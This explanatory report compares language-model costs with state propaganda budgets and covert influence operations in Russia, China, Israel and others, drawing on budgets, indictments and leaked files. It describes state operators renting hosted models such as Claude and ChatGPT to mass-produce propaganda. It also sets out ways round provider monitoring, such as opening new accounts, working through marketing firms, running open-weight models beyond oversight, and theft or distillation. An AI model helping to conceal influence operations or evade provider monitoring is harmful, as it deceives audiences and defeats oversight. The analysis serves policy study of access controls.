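# The cost of language models compared with state propaganda and influence budgets

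## What is being compared, and why

Governments spend money to shape what people believe at home and abroad. This pays for television channels and news agencies that carry the state's name, as well as fake accounts, front websites and hired firms that hide the state's involvement. All of this work takes a lot of writing, and since about 2020, software called language models has been able to produce fluent text on request. Comparing the price of a language model with what states already spend on persuasion can show which governments could afford one, whether it would save them money, and how much anyone can achieve by trying to keep it from them.

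### Open and covert persuasion

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University, defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. This is broader than what people usually mean by fake news, because the message may be true and the target may be a government's own citizens. For example, a campaign supporting Tanzania's government, which Twitter removed in 2021, filed false copyright complaints against local activists' accounts. Some operations aim to stir up people who already agree rather than to persuade, and others only try to distract, filling people's feeds so that an awkward story gets less attention. The aim affects how good the writing has to be. Distraction requires volume and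 can work with clumsy prose, but a misused idiom, or a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe, can expose an operator who poses as a local.

A state broadcaster is a news or television organization that is funded by a government and openly tied to it. Public funding alone does not mean that a government controls an outlet, so State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix*, a classification of the world's state and public media, also considers who appoints the board and who decides on coverage. It counts an outlet as mainly state-funded once direct state support reaches half the annual budget. Independent public media survive in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and a few other countries, but they are exceptions. State Media Monitor's *Global Study* (2026) lists 588 outlets in 168 jurisdictions and classes 493 of them as controlled or captured by governments, ruling parties or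 allied interests. Governments commonly run news outlets, and the cost often appears in a published budget.

A troll farm is an organisation that pays staff to post under false identities. The best known was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. According to the US Justice Department's 2018 announcement, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, it employed hundreds of people on a budget of millions of dollars a year, with departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, computing and finance. In July 2016 more than 80 of its employees worked on the American audience. According to a criminal complaint that the Justice Department filed the same year as the announcement, the agency was part of Project Lakhta, a larger effort that had a dozen Russian companies behind it and was only partly concerned with the United States. Troll farm staff work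 to quotas. At Cyber Front Z, an outfit with apparent links to the agency, a shift in 2022 meant 200 comments, according to a Russian reporter who passed the job interview and is cited in Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023).

States run open and covert work side by side. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and mapped about 3,000 of the channels most often involved. Official state channels made up 2.5% of these, openly state-controlled outlets 7%, and channels with hidden links to a state 4.5%. The remaining 86% were "aligned" with a state, meaning nobody had established who ran them. These shares are a poor guide to money or audience, because a throwaway account counts as much as a television network. Covert channels also carry material from open ones. The EEAS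 describes content linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reaching readers through intermediary sites that hid its origin.

A language model could replace only some of this spending. It can write and translate, but the state would still have to pay for studios, transmitters and camera crews. Musser also warns that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the posts. A broadcaster's budget therefore shows roughly what a state could afford, but it is a poor estimate of what the state would save by using a model.

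### What a language model is, and four ways to get one

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to instructions. It contains a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the system repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters each time to make the right word more likely. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021). After enough of this training, a system can also summarise an article, translate it, or write a tweet in the voice of an angry commuter.

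Training from scratch means building a new model from raw text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task, and it costs far less. Goldstein and colleagues recount that in 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the message board 4chan, then used it to post there more than 30,000 times in three days.

The easiest way for a state to get a model is to rent one. A hosted model stays on its owner's computers and customers use it through an account, so the owner can monitor their requests and refuse them. How well this works depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that the owner notices the misuse each time a text is generated. An operator who loses an account can open another, or work through a marketing firm that has legitimate reasons to hold one. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta,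 2026) describes state propagandists who rented Claude, a hosted model from the American company Anthropic. Iranians used it to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to mass-produce articles. The Iranian case comes from a threat report by Anthropic, which could see the activity because it hosts the model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker seeing how it is used. A website that offers the model's files can record who downloads them, but as Musser points out, monitoring ends with the download. The state then needs computers and people who know how to run the model on them.

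A state has the most control over a model it builds itself. It could choose the training text, or train the model on records of what people click and share. The final-run cost is the computing bill for the one training run that produced the released model. The full development cost also includes experiments, failed runs, staff, data and equipment. Goldstein and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model in 2022 at tens of millions of dollars or more, though in the same year the American firm MosaicML matched GPT-3, which had originally cost millions, for under $500,000. Some governments already have a model, or soon will, for reasons unrelated to propaganda. They get it through a national model programme, a government-funded or government-directed effort to build a language model for a country or its languages. If such a government later wants to use the model for propaganda, it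 will already have paid to build it.

A state can also steal a closed model's files through spies or a disloyal employee. Or it can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to copy much of the stronger model's ability without access to its files.

| Route | Paid once | Paid for each text | Who can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Almost nothing: an account and some practice | A usage fee, and a person's time to check the draft | The model's owner, as long as the account is in use |
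| Open-weight model | Computers or the rent on them; fine-tuning if the task calls for it | Electricity and machine time, and the checking | Nobody, once the download is complete |
| Own model | The full development cost | Electricity and machine time, and the checking | Sellers of chips and computing time may notice the build; no outsider sees the texts |
| Stolen or copied model | The break-in, or the queries and training for distillation; computers | Electricity and machine time, and the checking | The owner, during the theft or the copying; nobody afterwards |

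The cost of each text varies less between the routes than one might expect, because much of it is the wage of the person who checks the drafts. The usable-output rate is the share of a model's texts that an operator could post after at most a light edit. If that share is one in five, the checker reads five drafts for every post that goes out, and the model saves money only when reading five takes less time than writing one. Generating the text costs very little. At the 2023 prices that Musser used, a short post from OpenAI's best model cost about a quarter of a cent. An operator who trusts the model enough to skip checking pays little more than that.

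### Where the question came from

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed language model of its type. Tamkin and colleagues, who wrote up the meeting without naming the speakers, report that participants disagreed about propaganda. One doubted that the danger was large, since photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and had taught people to be wary. Another view was that "human labor may still be more cost-effective", even if a machine could do the job. Others thought a machine would be much cheaper than training and paying people. The participants agreed that someone should study the economics with real evidence.

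At the time, GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI, which asked applicants how they planned to use it. Some at the meeting guessed that a leading developer had six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. Downloadable models took somewhat longer to catch up, but by September 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, an open-weight model with as many parameters as GPT-3, and the Russian company Yandex had put a 100-billion-parameter Russian-language model online.

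A few months later, in January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues assessed what states could do. The most capable models were still private or accessible only through an account, they wrote, but a propagandist could probably fine-tune a public model to do remarkably well at a specific task. Most individuals might not manage this, but it was "likely feasible for any nation-state as well as many non-state actors", including firms and wealthy people. They did not test the claim about "any" nation-state country by country, because the study deliberately focused on the technology rather than particular actors. They were more guarded about building a new model. A determined country could make the investment, but it would be large and risky. Existing models could already write convincing tweets, so a better one might add little if most operations rely on many short posts.

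Later that year, Musser, one of the co-authors, used a cost model to study the workshop's question and concluded that states were unlikely to gain economically from training models specifically for influence operations.

### Three questions, and what hangs on them

Whether a state can afford to build its own language model, whether building one makes financial sense, and whether the state needs one are separate questions. Suppose a training run costs $5 million, and a government spends $100 million a year on a foreign-language channel and $200,000 a year on wages for its troll farm's writers. The government can afford a model if it can also get the chips and engineers. But the model would take 25 years to earn back its cost, even if it replaced every writer and cost nothing to run, so building it would not make financial sense. And if the government can download a free model that already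 writes passable comments in the target audience's language, it does not need its own.

A state might also build its own model at a loss because it wants secrecy, or because no available model handles the language it needs well. Goldstein and colleagues observed that models do best in the languages most common in their training data, which favours some targets over others. Propagandists may also care more about convenience than about expected savings. Musser points to deepfakes, meaning fabricated images and video, which remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. AI-made images became common in disinformation only when easy-to-use tools arrived.

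The question of need matters most for policy. Access-based controls limit who can use, download, copy or build a capable model. A company might close a suspicious account or keep its model's files private, and a government might restrict chip exports. Each control blocks a particular route, so it constrains only those who have no other way to get a good enough model. Closing an account doesn't stop an operator who runs a downloaded model, and a shortage of training chips doesn't affect one who only planned to rent access.

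Goldstein and colleagues expected limits on hosted models to lose much of their effect if public models were sufficient for propagandists. They did not dismiss the limits, because as long as the best hosted model is much better than the best public one, an operator who has to use the public one gives up part of the saving. But they also noted that governments, often the propagandists with the most impact, are the most able to get round restrictions on hardware. The effect of a control also depends on the task. A troll farm that wants to flood a hashtag can use a weak model, while one whose staff must pass for neighbours in a small town's Facebook group may need a strong one, so the same control could hinder only the second.

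## Published budgets of state broadcasters and information agencies

Russia publishes unusually detailed figures for its state media. The Russian Finance Ministry's *Бюджет для граждан* (2025), or "Budget for Citizens", is a public summary of the 2026 draft budget, which the government sent to parliament in September 2025. It lists planned spending of 146.3 billion roubles on mass media in 2026, about a third of one per cent of planned federal spending and a little over 1% of the defence budget.

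The dollar value depends on the exchange rate. The ministry assumed 92.2 roubles to the dollar for 2026, which gives $1.59 billion. The Moscow Times (2025), an independent newspaper, rounded the sum to 146 billion roubles and converted it at a stronger rouble rate, to $1.78 billion. The difference of nearly $200 million is larger than the annual budgets of some of the broadcasters involved.

### Where the Russian money goes

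The largest recipient is TV-Novosti, the parent of the international channel RT. The New Times' *The Kremlin will increase spending on state propaganda to a new record* (2025) lists 32.08 billion roubles for it in the 2026 draft budget. VGTRK, which runs the domestic channels Rossiya-1 and Rossiya-24, was to get 24.69 billion. Rossiya Segodnya, which owns the news agency RIA Novosti, was to get 11.18 billion, and the news agency TASS 5.01 billion. Channel One was to get 6 billion to make programmes and share another 20.68 billion with other channels for broadcasting. Another 25.96 billion was for the Institute for Internet Development, which the Moscow Times describes as one of the Kremlin's main vehicles for propaganda aimed at young people.

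Another widely cited total, 106.4 billion roubles, covers only television and leaves out the news agencies and internet funding. This roughly matches the items above. The amounts for VGTRK, Channel One, the small public channel OTR, the transmission subsidies and RT's parent add up to about 100 billion, and minor items could make up the rest.

The television total alone greatly overstates the growth in Russia's state media budget. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Propaganda worth billions* reports that television funding rose almost one and a half times in a year. The whole media heading grew by at most 7%, so other parts of it must have shrunk, or officials must have moved some items under television. Ukrinform's *Russia boosts spending on TV propaganda* reports that the largest increase went to entertainment and secondary channels, whose subsidies more than doubled.

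The budget item closest to troll farm spending is 731.8 million roubles for promoting content on the internet, which Khomenko's *Putin Doubles Down on Propaganda With Record Spending in 2026 Budget* converts to $8.9 million. According to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, it helps to fund Telegram channels, YouTube shows, bloggers and news aggregators. Russia clearly spends more than this online. The Institute for Internet Development gets about 35 times as much, and the Center reports that the 2025 budget gave 4.5 billion roubles to Solovyov Live, a television presenter's internet channel.

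### From plan to final spending

These are all planned sums, and plans change. The Moscow Times reported that media spending would rise 6.6% in 2026, from 137.2 billion roubles in 2025. But parliament amended the 2025 budget in July of that year, and the Finance Ministry's figure for the amended budget is 140.3 billion. From that base, the rise is 4.3%, close to the 4% inflation the ministry forecast for 2026.

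The often repeated comparison with 2021, the last year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, also ignores inflation. Spending has risen 28% in roubles since then, but the ministry's inflation figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 compound to about 22%, and official inflation in 2022 alone was nearly 12%. The "record" budget therefore probably buys less than the 2021 budget did.

The 2026 total also grew after the draft. Sostav.ru's *Кабмин хочет снизить госрасходы на СМИ* (2026), a trade-press summary of the newspaper Vedomosti's reporting on the 2027 draft, gives 148.2 billion roubles for 2026. Nearly all of the increase probably went to Channel One. Sostav.ru describes the channel's planned 6 billion for 2027 as a 25% cut, which implies that it received about 8 billion in 2026, 2 billion more than in the original draft.

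The government first planned a deep cut for 2027, with spending under the media heading falling to 100.4 billion roubles in the ministry's 2025 booklet. The investigative site IStories, as cited by the Moscow Times, expected RT and VGTRK to lose around a third of their funding. The Moscow Times' *3 миллиарда в неделю* (2026) ("3 billion a week") instead reports 145.7 billion for 2027, from the explanatory note to the new draft. Sostav.ru puts the total at 145.8 billion, including 30.7 billion for RT's parent, 25 billion for VGTRK, 10.8 billion for Rossiya Segodnya and 4.8 billion for TASS.

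On 16 November 2026 a parliamentary committee approved amendments worth another 4 billion roubles for state media, half of it for Channel One, according to the parliamentary newspaper's *Государственные СМИ получат больше бюджетных денег* (2026). President Putin signed the budget two weeks later, as reported in Meduza's *Putin signs Russia's 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026). If the signed budget kept the amendments unchanged, the 2027 total is close to 150 billion roubles, a small rise instead of the small cut newspapers had reported in October.

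The new budget again shows a steep fall in later years, to 97.7 billion roubles in 2028 and 96.8 billion in 2029. The early plan for 2027 proved too low, so these figures are weak evidence of what Russia will spend. Multi-year totals such as Ukrinform's 246 billion roubles for television in 2026–2028 are also doubtful, since the figures for two of those three years came from the low early plans.

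Final spending figures would be better evidence than these budgets, but for 2025 the ministry's booklet gives the amended budget law rather than actual spending. The nearest substitute is a Moscow Times estimate, cited by Khomenko, that Russia spent nearly 500 billion roubles on state propaganda between the start of the full-scale war and September 2025. That averages roughly 140 billion a year, so actual spending seems to have kept up with the published budgets.

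### Reports from a party to the war

Much of the English-language coverage of these budgets comes from Ukraine, some of it from the Ukrainian government. Ukrinform is the state news agency, and it takes its television figures from the Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body. Khomenko writes for United24 Media, a government-backed site. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center is non-governmental, but it also writes as an opponent of Russia in wartime.

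These sources' main total is sound, because it matches the Russian Finance Ministry's. But several of them took it from the same Moscow Times article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their wording is less reliable than their numbers. *Russia to cut defence spending in 2026 but sharply boost propaganda funding* (Diakonov, 2025) reports an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The ministry's tables do show defence spending falling by about 4%, but spending on security and law enforcement rises by almost as much in roubles, and media funding rises by only 4.3%, which is too little to call a sharp boost.

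### Other governments

The United States pays for foreign broadcasting through the Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Congress gave it about $867 million for fiscal year 2024. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to shrink to the legal minimum, and it put most of Voice of America's staff on leave. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $153 million to close the agency. Congress instead approved roughly $650 million, more than four times the request but about a quarter less than in fiscal 2024.

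The British Foreign Office gave the BBC World Service a grant of £137 million for 2025–26, which is the part of its funding that the government can most directly raise or cut. Most of the rest comes from the licence fee that households pay to watch television.

Israel funds public diplomacy (*hasbara* in Hebrew) mainly through campaigns and outreach. For 2025, the government agreed to add 545 million shekels (about $150 million) to the Foreign Ministry's budget for this work, more than 20 times what the ministry had spent on it in earlier years. Such a budget can grow this quickly in wartime.

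Iran's annual budget law includes a subsidy in rials for the state broadcaster, IRIB, which controls domestic television and runs the English-language channel Press TV. Converting the subsidy to dollars is difficult because Iran has long had official exchange rates far from the market rate, so its dollar value can be several times higher at one rate than at another. Qatar's government funds the international broadcaster Al Jazeera but does not publish the network's accounts, which makes its budget even harder to estimate.

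### China's 10 billion dollars

China does not publish a total for its foreign propaganda spending. The most quoted figure, about $10 billion a year, goes back to "China's Soft-Power Push", a 2015 article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* by the American political scientist David Shambaugh. Shambaugh attributed it to analysts, without naming them or showing a calculation. Later reports and speeches have repeated the number, often without its date, and the repetition has made it look better established than it is.

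An older figure has a clearer origin. In January 2009 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Beijing was preparing to spend 45 billion yuan, then about $6.6 billion, on expanding its main state media overseas. The money was for a planned expansion, not an annual budget, so the figure cannot confirm Shambaugh's number.

The $10 billion figure is best treated as an informed guess, more than a decade old, about the order of magnitude. It is too imprecise to support a claim that China outspends Russia by a particular multiple, but it is still useful for judging what China could afford. Even a fifth of that amount would exceed everything under the media heading in Russia's budget, including domestic television.

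| Country | Body or purpose | Year | Local currency | US dollars | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | All state media | 2026 | 146.3 billion roubles | $1.76 billion | Draft budget |
| Russia | RT's parent body | 2026 | 32.08 billion roubles | $385 million | Press report of the draft budget |
| Russia | Promoting content online | 2026 | 731.8 million roubles | $8.8 million | Press report of the draft budget |
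| Russia | All state media | 2027 | 145.8 billion roubles, before amendments | $1.75 billion | Press report of the draft budget |
| United States | Agency for Global Media | Fiscal 2024 | – | $867 million | Approved by Congress |
| United States | Agency for Global Media | Fiscal 2026 | – | About $650 million | Approved by Congress; the request was $153 million |
| United Kingdom | Foreign Office grant to the BBC World Service | 2025–26 | £137 million | About $180 million | Government grant |
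| Israel | Addition for public diplomacy | 2025 | 545 million shekels | About $150 million | Government budget agreement |
| China | Foreign propaganda | About 2015 | – | About $10 billion | Scholar's estimate, no method given |

Amounts in the Russian rows are converted at 83.25 roubles to the dollar, the central bank rate on 1 October 2026, which appeared alongside Vedomosti's *Правительство планирует снизить госрасходы на СМИ в 2027 году* (2026).

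### What a budget line cannot show

Ranking these countries by budget size would be misleading because their budgets serve different audiences. The American agency broadcasts to people abroad, while most of Russia's media money pays for television that Russians watch. RT's parent gets 22% of the Russian heading. Adding all of Rossiya Segodnya, which serves foreign audiences through Sputnik but also runs RIA Novosti for Russians, brings the share to about 30%, or $520 million. By this measure, Russia's main outlets for foreign audiences cost less than the American ones did before the cuts, and less than Congress approved for the American ones for 2026.

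Governments also fund persuasion under other budget headings. Russia in the World, a programme to promote "traditional spiritual and moral values" among young foreigners, is part of a national project on youth and children. According to the Moscow Times, its budget was to more than double in 2026, from 5.5 billion roubles to 11.9 billion, which is more than Rossiya Segodnya gets. The state also pays to control what people can read. CNews' *Как власти потратят триллион на ИТ, медиа и связь* (2026) reports that the draft budget for 2027–2029 allocates 99 billion roubles to the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, including 68 billion to maintain systems that control the internet.

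Some spending does not appear in published budgets at all. A person with knowledge of the Russian budget process told Reuters that military spending often exceeds its targets and may sit inside other categories (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). A government could hide the much smaller cost of a troll farm in the same way. Published budgets are therefore close to useless for estimating spending on covert work, and court papers and leaked files are better evidence.

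Governments also cannot always move money out of a large media budget. Russia's draft budget for 2027 sets aside 36.7 billion roubles, a quarter of state media spending, to transmit channels in towns of fewer than 100,000 people, and a language model would not reduce that cost. Much of the rest goes to organisations whose managers will defend their share. In Britain, ministers cannot simply turn the World Service's grant into a propaganda fund, because the BBC has editorial control of the service.

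The November amendments better indicate how much money Russia can find at short notice. Within about seven weeks of submitting the draft budget, the government added 4 billion roubles (about $48 million) for state media without closing a channel. The same package added 5.17 billion roubles to the federal artificial intelligence project, which covers the adoption of large Russian-made models. A government may therefore be able to fund a language model without drawing on its broadcasters' budgets.

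Spending is a poor guide to audience size. Channel One has lost a quarter of its viewers since early 2022, according to the Moscow Times figures that Khomenko cites, and the daily users of *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, a subsidised newspaper, have fallen from 6.5 million to 4.3 million. Russia kept its media budget near a record in roubles while those audiences shrank. It evidently does not require its media spending to win more viewers, and it might not require that of spending on a language model either.

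## Court papers and leaked files on covert operations

In February 2018 American prosecutors indicted the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm. Seven months later they charged Elena Khusyaynova, whom they described as the chief accountant of Project Lakhta, the larger effort that included the agency. She had sent itemised budgets about once a month to Concord, a pair of companies that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled. Prosecutors quoted from these budgets, which were unusually detailed for a covert operation.

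### Project Lakhta's accounts

By September 2016 the agency was asking Concord for more than 73 million roubles a month, including about a million for bonuses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* puts this at over $1.25 million. Actual spending was lower than the $15 million a year this implies. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement against Khusyaynova, reports spending of about 720 million roubles in 2016 and 733 million in 2017, or $12 million and $12.2 million at Holt's flat rate of 60 roubles to the dollar. The rouble averaged about 67 to the dollar in 2016, so that year's spending was probably nearer $10.7 million.

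The project's proposed budget for January 2016 to June 2018 was over $35 million, the largest figure in the two cases. More than $10 million of that was for the first half of 2018. The rest roughly matches what the project spent in 2016 and 2017, so Concord seems to have paid about what Khusyaynova asked for in those years.

For 2018, the complaint gives only plans and payment requests. Planned monthly spending rose from about 100 million roubles in February to 114 million in June, compared with an average monthly cost of 61 million in 2017. The payment requests Holt lists for February, April, May and June total about 70% of the sums planned for those months, though the list may be incomplete.

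*#TrollTracker*, an analysis of the complaint by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, interpreted this budget growth as a sign that the funders were seeing a good return, but its other findings make that doubtful. The complaint quotes managers' instructions for exploiting ten news articles, and DFRLab searched Twitter's archive of the troll farm's posts to see whether staff had followed them. Few accounts shared any of the articles, and nearly all of those that did used an automatic retweeting tool. Managers had marked an attack on Senator Marco Rubio as very important, but only one account retweeted it. The work may have moved to other platforms after Twitter suspended many of the accounts in late 2017. But a budget can also grow because a contractor keeps asking for more money, and the Justice Department did not allege that the operation changed the result of the 2016 election.

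### Where the money went

Khusyaynova's accounts list even rent, utility bills and rubbish collection. They include domain names, proxy servers to hide the staff's location, and software for managing Twitter posts and gaining followers. They also record payments for advertisements, bloggers, online videos and "activists".

Advertising was a very small part of the budget. The proposed budget for the first half of 2018 included just over $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram, and $18,000 for bloggers and for building up Twitter accounts, together about 0.8% of the total. Neither case gives a total for wages, but with hundreds of people on the payroll, wages were probably the largest item.

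Only some of those people wrote posts. The staff who ran false American identities worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and had lists of US holidays so they could post on suitable days. Others had technical or administrative jobs, or worked for Project Lakhta's news sites. Two employees spent three weeks in June 2014 travelling through nine American states to gather intelligence. Even a language model that wrote perfectly would have left most of these costs in place, and it could have saved at most the $12.2 million that the whole project cost in 2017.

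Not all of this money went towards influencing Americans. Project Lakhta also targeted Ukraine, the European Union and Russia itself, and its budgets grouped some American and European items under one heading. Neither document gives a total headcount, but if the whole effort had, for illustration, 400 staff, the American project's staff of about 80 in mid-2016 would be a fifth of them. A fair guess at the American share of that year's spending would then also be a fifth, or a little over $2 million. It is therefore misleading to describe $1.25 million a month, or $35 million, as the price of interfering in an American election.

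Holt's statement includes only what was needed to establish probable cause, so the published figures are the ones prosecutors chose to include. For example, they cover advertising on Facebook and Instagram but not on VKontakte, the Russian social network, although the budgets had a line for it. No court has tested the figures, because Khusyaynova has not stood trial and prosecutors dropped their case against Concord in 2020. After years of denials, Prigozhin announced in 2023 that he had founded and run the agency, which helps to establish who was behind it but not how much it cost.

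It is less clear whether this was state spending. Concord held government contracts to feed schoolchildren and soldiers, so public money may have paid for the troll farm indirectly. Concord disguised the payments as software support and spread them over about fourteen bank accounts. In roubles, the 2017 total was about 2% of the amount allocated to RT's parent company in Russia's 2026 draft budget, or under 5% after adjusting for inflation.

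### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow public relations firm that works much more directly for the Russian state. Since 2022 it has helped run Doppelgänger, a campaign that copies the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post* and fills the copies with pro-Russian articles. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the firm used Meta's advertising system to spread the material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which the FBI used to seize 32 web domains, draws on the firm's own papers, including notes by its head, Ilya Gambashidze, on at least 20 meetings at the Russian presidential administration between April 2022 and April 2023.

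No reliable total exists for what the firm receives. LiberoReporter (2025), a magazine summarising a Swedish study of leaked SDA files, describes a "system" that costs over 600 million euros a year. The "system" seems to be the whole network of agencies, non-profits and contractors around the presidential administration. The sum is about two-fifths of Russia's published budget for all state media, which is far too much for one public relations firm. The figure is also second-hand, so it is best left out of any comparison.

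The smaller bills are more useful. According to the affidavit, setting up nine of the campaign's websites, including Warfare Insider and Holyland Herald, cost $250.76 in total. That covered leasing the domain names and the first month of hosting. The FBI also found at least 27 translation invoices, worth thousands of dollars in all. Some of the file names on them matched headlines on the fake *Washington Post* and Fox News sites. A language model could do nearly all of that translation, but it would save only thousands of dollars on these invoices.

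One leaked plan budgets for content separately from other costs. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes an SDA proposal for a fake research institute in Haifa that would give journalists a respectable source to quote. An office, registration, equipment and salaries for three Israeli founders would cost 8.8 million roubles (about $125,000) for the first six months. The firm set aside another 3 million roubles a month for creating and promoting content. If it paid that sum in all six months, content and promotion would take two-thirds of a total of about $380,000. The plan does not separate writing from promotion, and there is no sign that anyone set up the institute.

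### Claims of output

The SDA's papers contain more about volume than about money. One plan in the affidavit sets a target of 1,000 comments a day in each of France and Germany, or 60,000 a month in total. At the 2023 price in Musser's cost study, a quarter of a cent for a short post, a hosted model could draft all of them for about $150 a month. The planners were more worried about delivery. They warned against linking to the campaign's own sites in the comments, because social networks delete such links as spam when they are posted in bulk. Another plan called for "perishable" accounts, which the firm evidently expected to lose.

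According to VSquare, the firm claimed in a leaked report that its "Russian Digital Army" posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, far more than it had claimed before. The internal records list only eight "commentators" and a bot farm operator. If the eight had written every comment, each would have produced about 35,000 a day, so either software posted nearly all of them or the firm made up the number.

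Outside evidence suggests that the volume is at least possible. Analysts at the German Federal Foreign Office attributed to Doppelgänger several million tweets posted within a few weeks, sometimes several a second. Automated accounts can reach such totals by posting the same text repeatedly. The firm's claim of 39,899 "content units" in the same four months, or about 10,000 a month, is a better guide to how much new material it made. More than 7,000 of these were videos, memes and graphics.

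The SDA had reason to exaggerate its effect as well as its output, because evidence of Western alarm could help it renew its contract even if the campaign changed no one's mind. It kept a list of 15 Western publications about Doppelgänger, including reports by Meta and *Le Monde*, and presented them as proof that the West feared the project. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of more than 3,000 leaked files, concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the SDA had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

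A second leak of several dozen files shows the same habit. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, found an internal report claiming over 86 million views for a false story that Ukraine's president had bought a luxury flat in Dubai. Many of the files have no clear author, so it is not always certain that the SDA ran the operations they describe. Britain's sanctions of May 2026 are firmer evidence of the firm's size, because they named 49 people who worked for it, including writers, translators and video makers.

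The second leak also describes work that no language model could do. A team of six travelled to Paris in September 2025, left pigs' heads outside mosques and cultural centres, and then left the country. The internal report ends with a long list of news articles about the operation. The client got worldwide coverage for the price of some travel and a few days' work, without writing the stories itself.

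### GoLaxy and China's market for public opinion

GoLaxy is a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed internal documents from the company. GoLaxy claims in them that it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government with a "Smart Propaganda System" aimed at individual social media users, according to the *New York Times* report held by the AI Incident Database. The researchers told Defense One (2025) that GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and had worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. There is no public confirmation that the government controls GoLaxy directly.

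Very little is known about GoLaxy's finances. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) gives a valuation of $44.2 million, which the data firm PitchBook recorded in August 2022. That estimate covers the whole company, including its ordinary data analysis business, so it doesn't show how much China paid for propaganda.

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) explains that better figures are hard to find because public records in China mostly cover domestic work and largely omit foreign campaigns. Local governments, courts and hospitals publish many of their contracts for monitoring public opinion, but military and intelligence units usually do not disclose detailed purchases.

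The leaked files suggest that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating false identities on Facebook. To avoid detection, it gave each identity its own device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, so each new one adds to the cost, however cheap the writing is. Ohlberg describes most of the industry's systems as semi-automatic, with people still doing much of the work. A language model would probably help these firms most with foreign languages, because they struggle to find enough staff who can write them well.

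### The 448 million comments

Another Chinese leak documents in detail propaganda that costs almost no extra money. In 2014 an anonymous blogger published emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the southern province of Jiangxi. Government offices had written to report the comments their staff had posted online. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied the archive in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017). They found 43,797 fabricated posts from more than 200 government offices in 2,341 emails from 2013 and 2014. Most of the posts praised China or the party instead of arguing with critics.

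The researchers scaled up from the district to a national estimate of 448 million comments a year, assuming that other parts of China fabricated posts at similar rates. A little over half would appear on government websites. The remaining 212 million or so would be mixed in with ordinary posts on commercial social media, making up about one in every 178 posts there.

The researchers also looked for similar accounts elsewhere in China and asked their owners, by direct message, whether they did this kind of work. Nearly 60% said yes, about the same share as among the known posters in Zhanggong. This is good evidence that the practice was widespread, but it does not confirm the estimated total, which is too high if Zhanggong was more active than most districts. The estimate is also more than a decade old.

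These commenters are popularly known as the "50-Cent Party", after the fee they supposedly earn for each post. King and colleagues found no evidence of such a fee. Nearly all the writers were government employees, apparently posting alongside their ordinary jobs. As Ohlberg notes, pay arrangements vary, and the Communist Youth League alone has organised 20 million part-time volunteers. At Musser's price, a hosted model could draft 448 million short posts for about $1.1 million. But China would save little money by switching to a model, since it hardly pays for the writing now. It would free up the employees' time, and perhaps get posts that look less alike.

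### Israeli and American contracts

The *New York Times* reported in June 2024, citing Israeli officials and documents, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had allocated about $2 million to a covert campaign and hired the Tel Aviv political marketing firm STOIC to run it. Hundreds of fake accounts posed as Americans and urged members of Congress, especially Black Democrats, to support funding for Israel's military. The firm also ran three fake news sites and wrote many of its posts with ChatGPT. The ministry denied involvement.

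Before publishing its findings, Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts that it linked to STOIC. The Israeli monitoring group FakeReporter counted about 40,000 followers, many of them possibly bots, across the campaign's accounts on all platforms. If the ministry spent the full $2 million, it paid about $50 for each follower. STOIC already had a language model to do much of its writing, so a better one might not have lowered that price.

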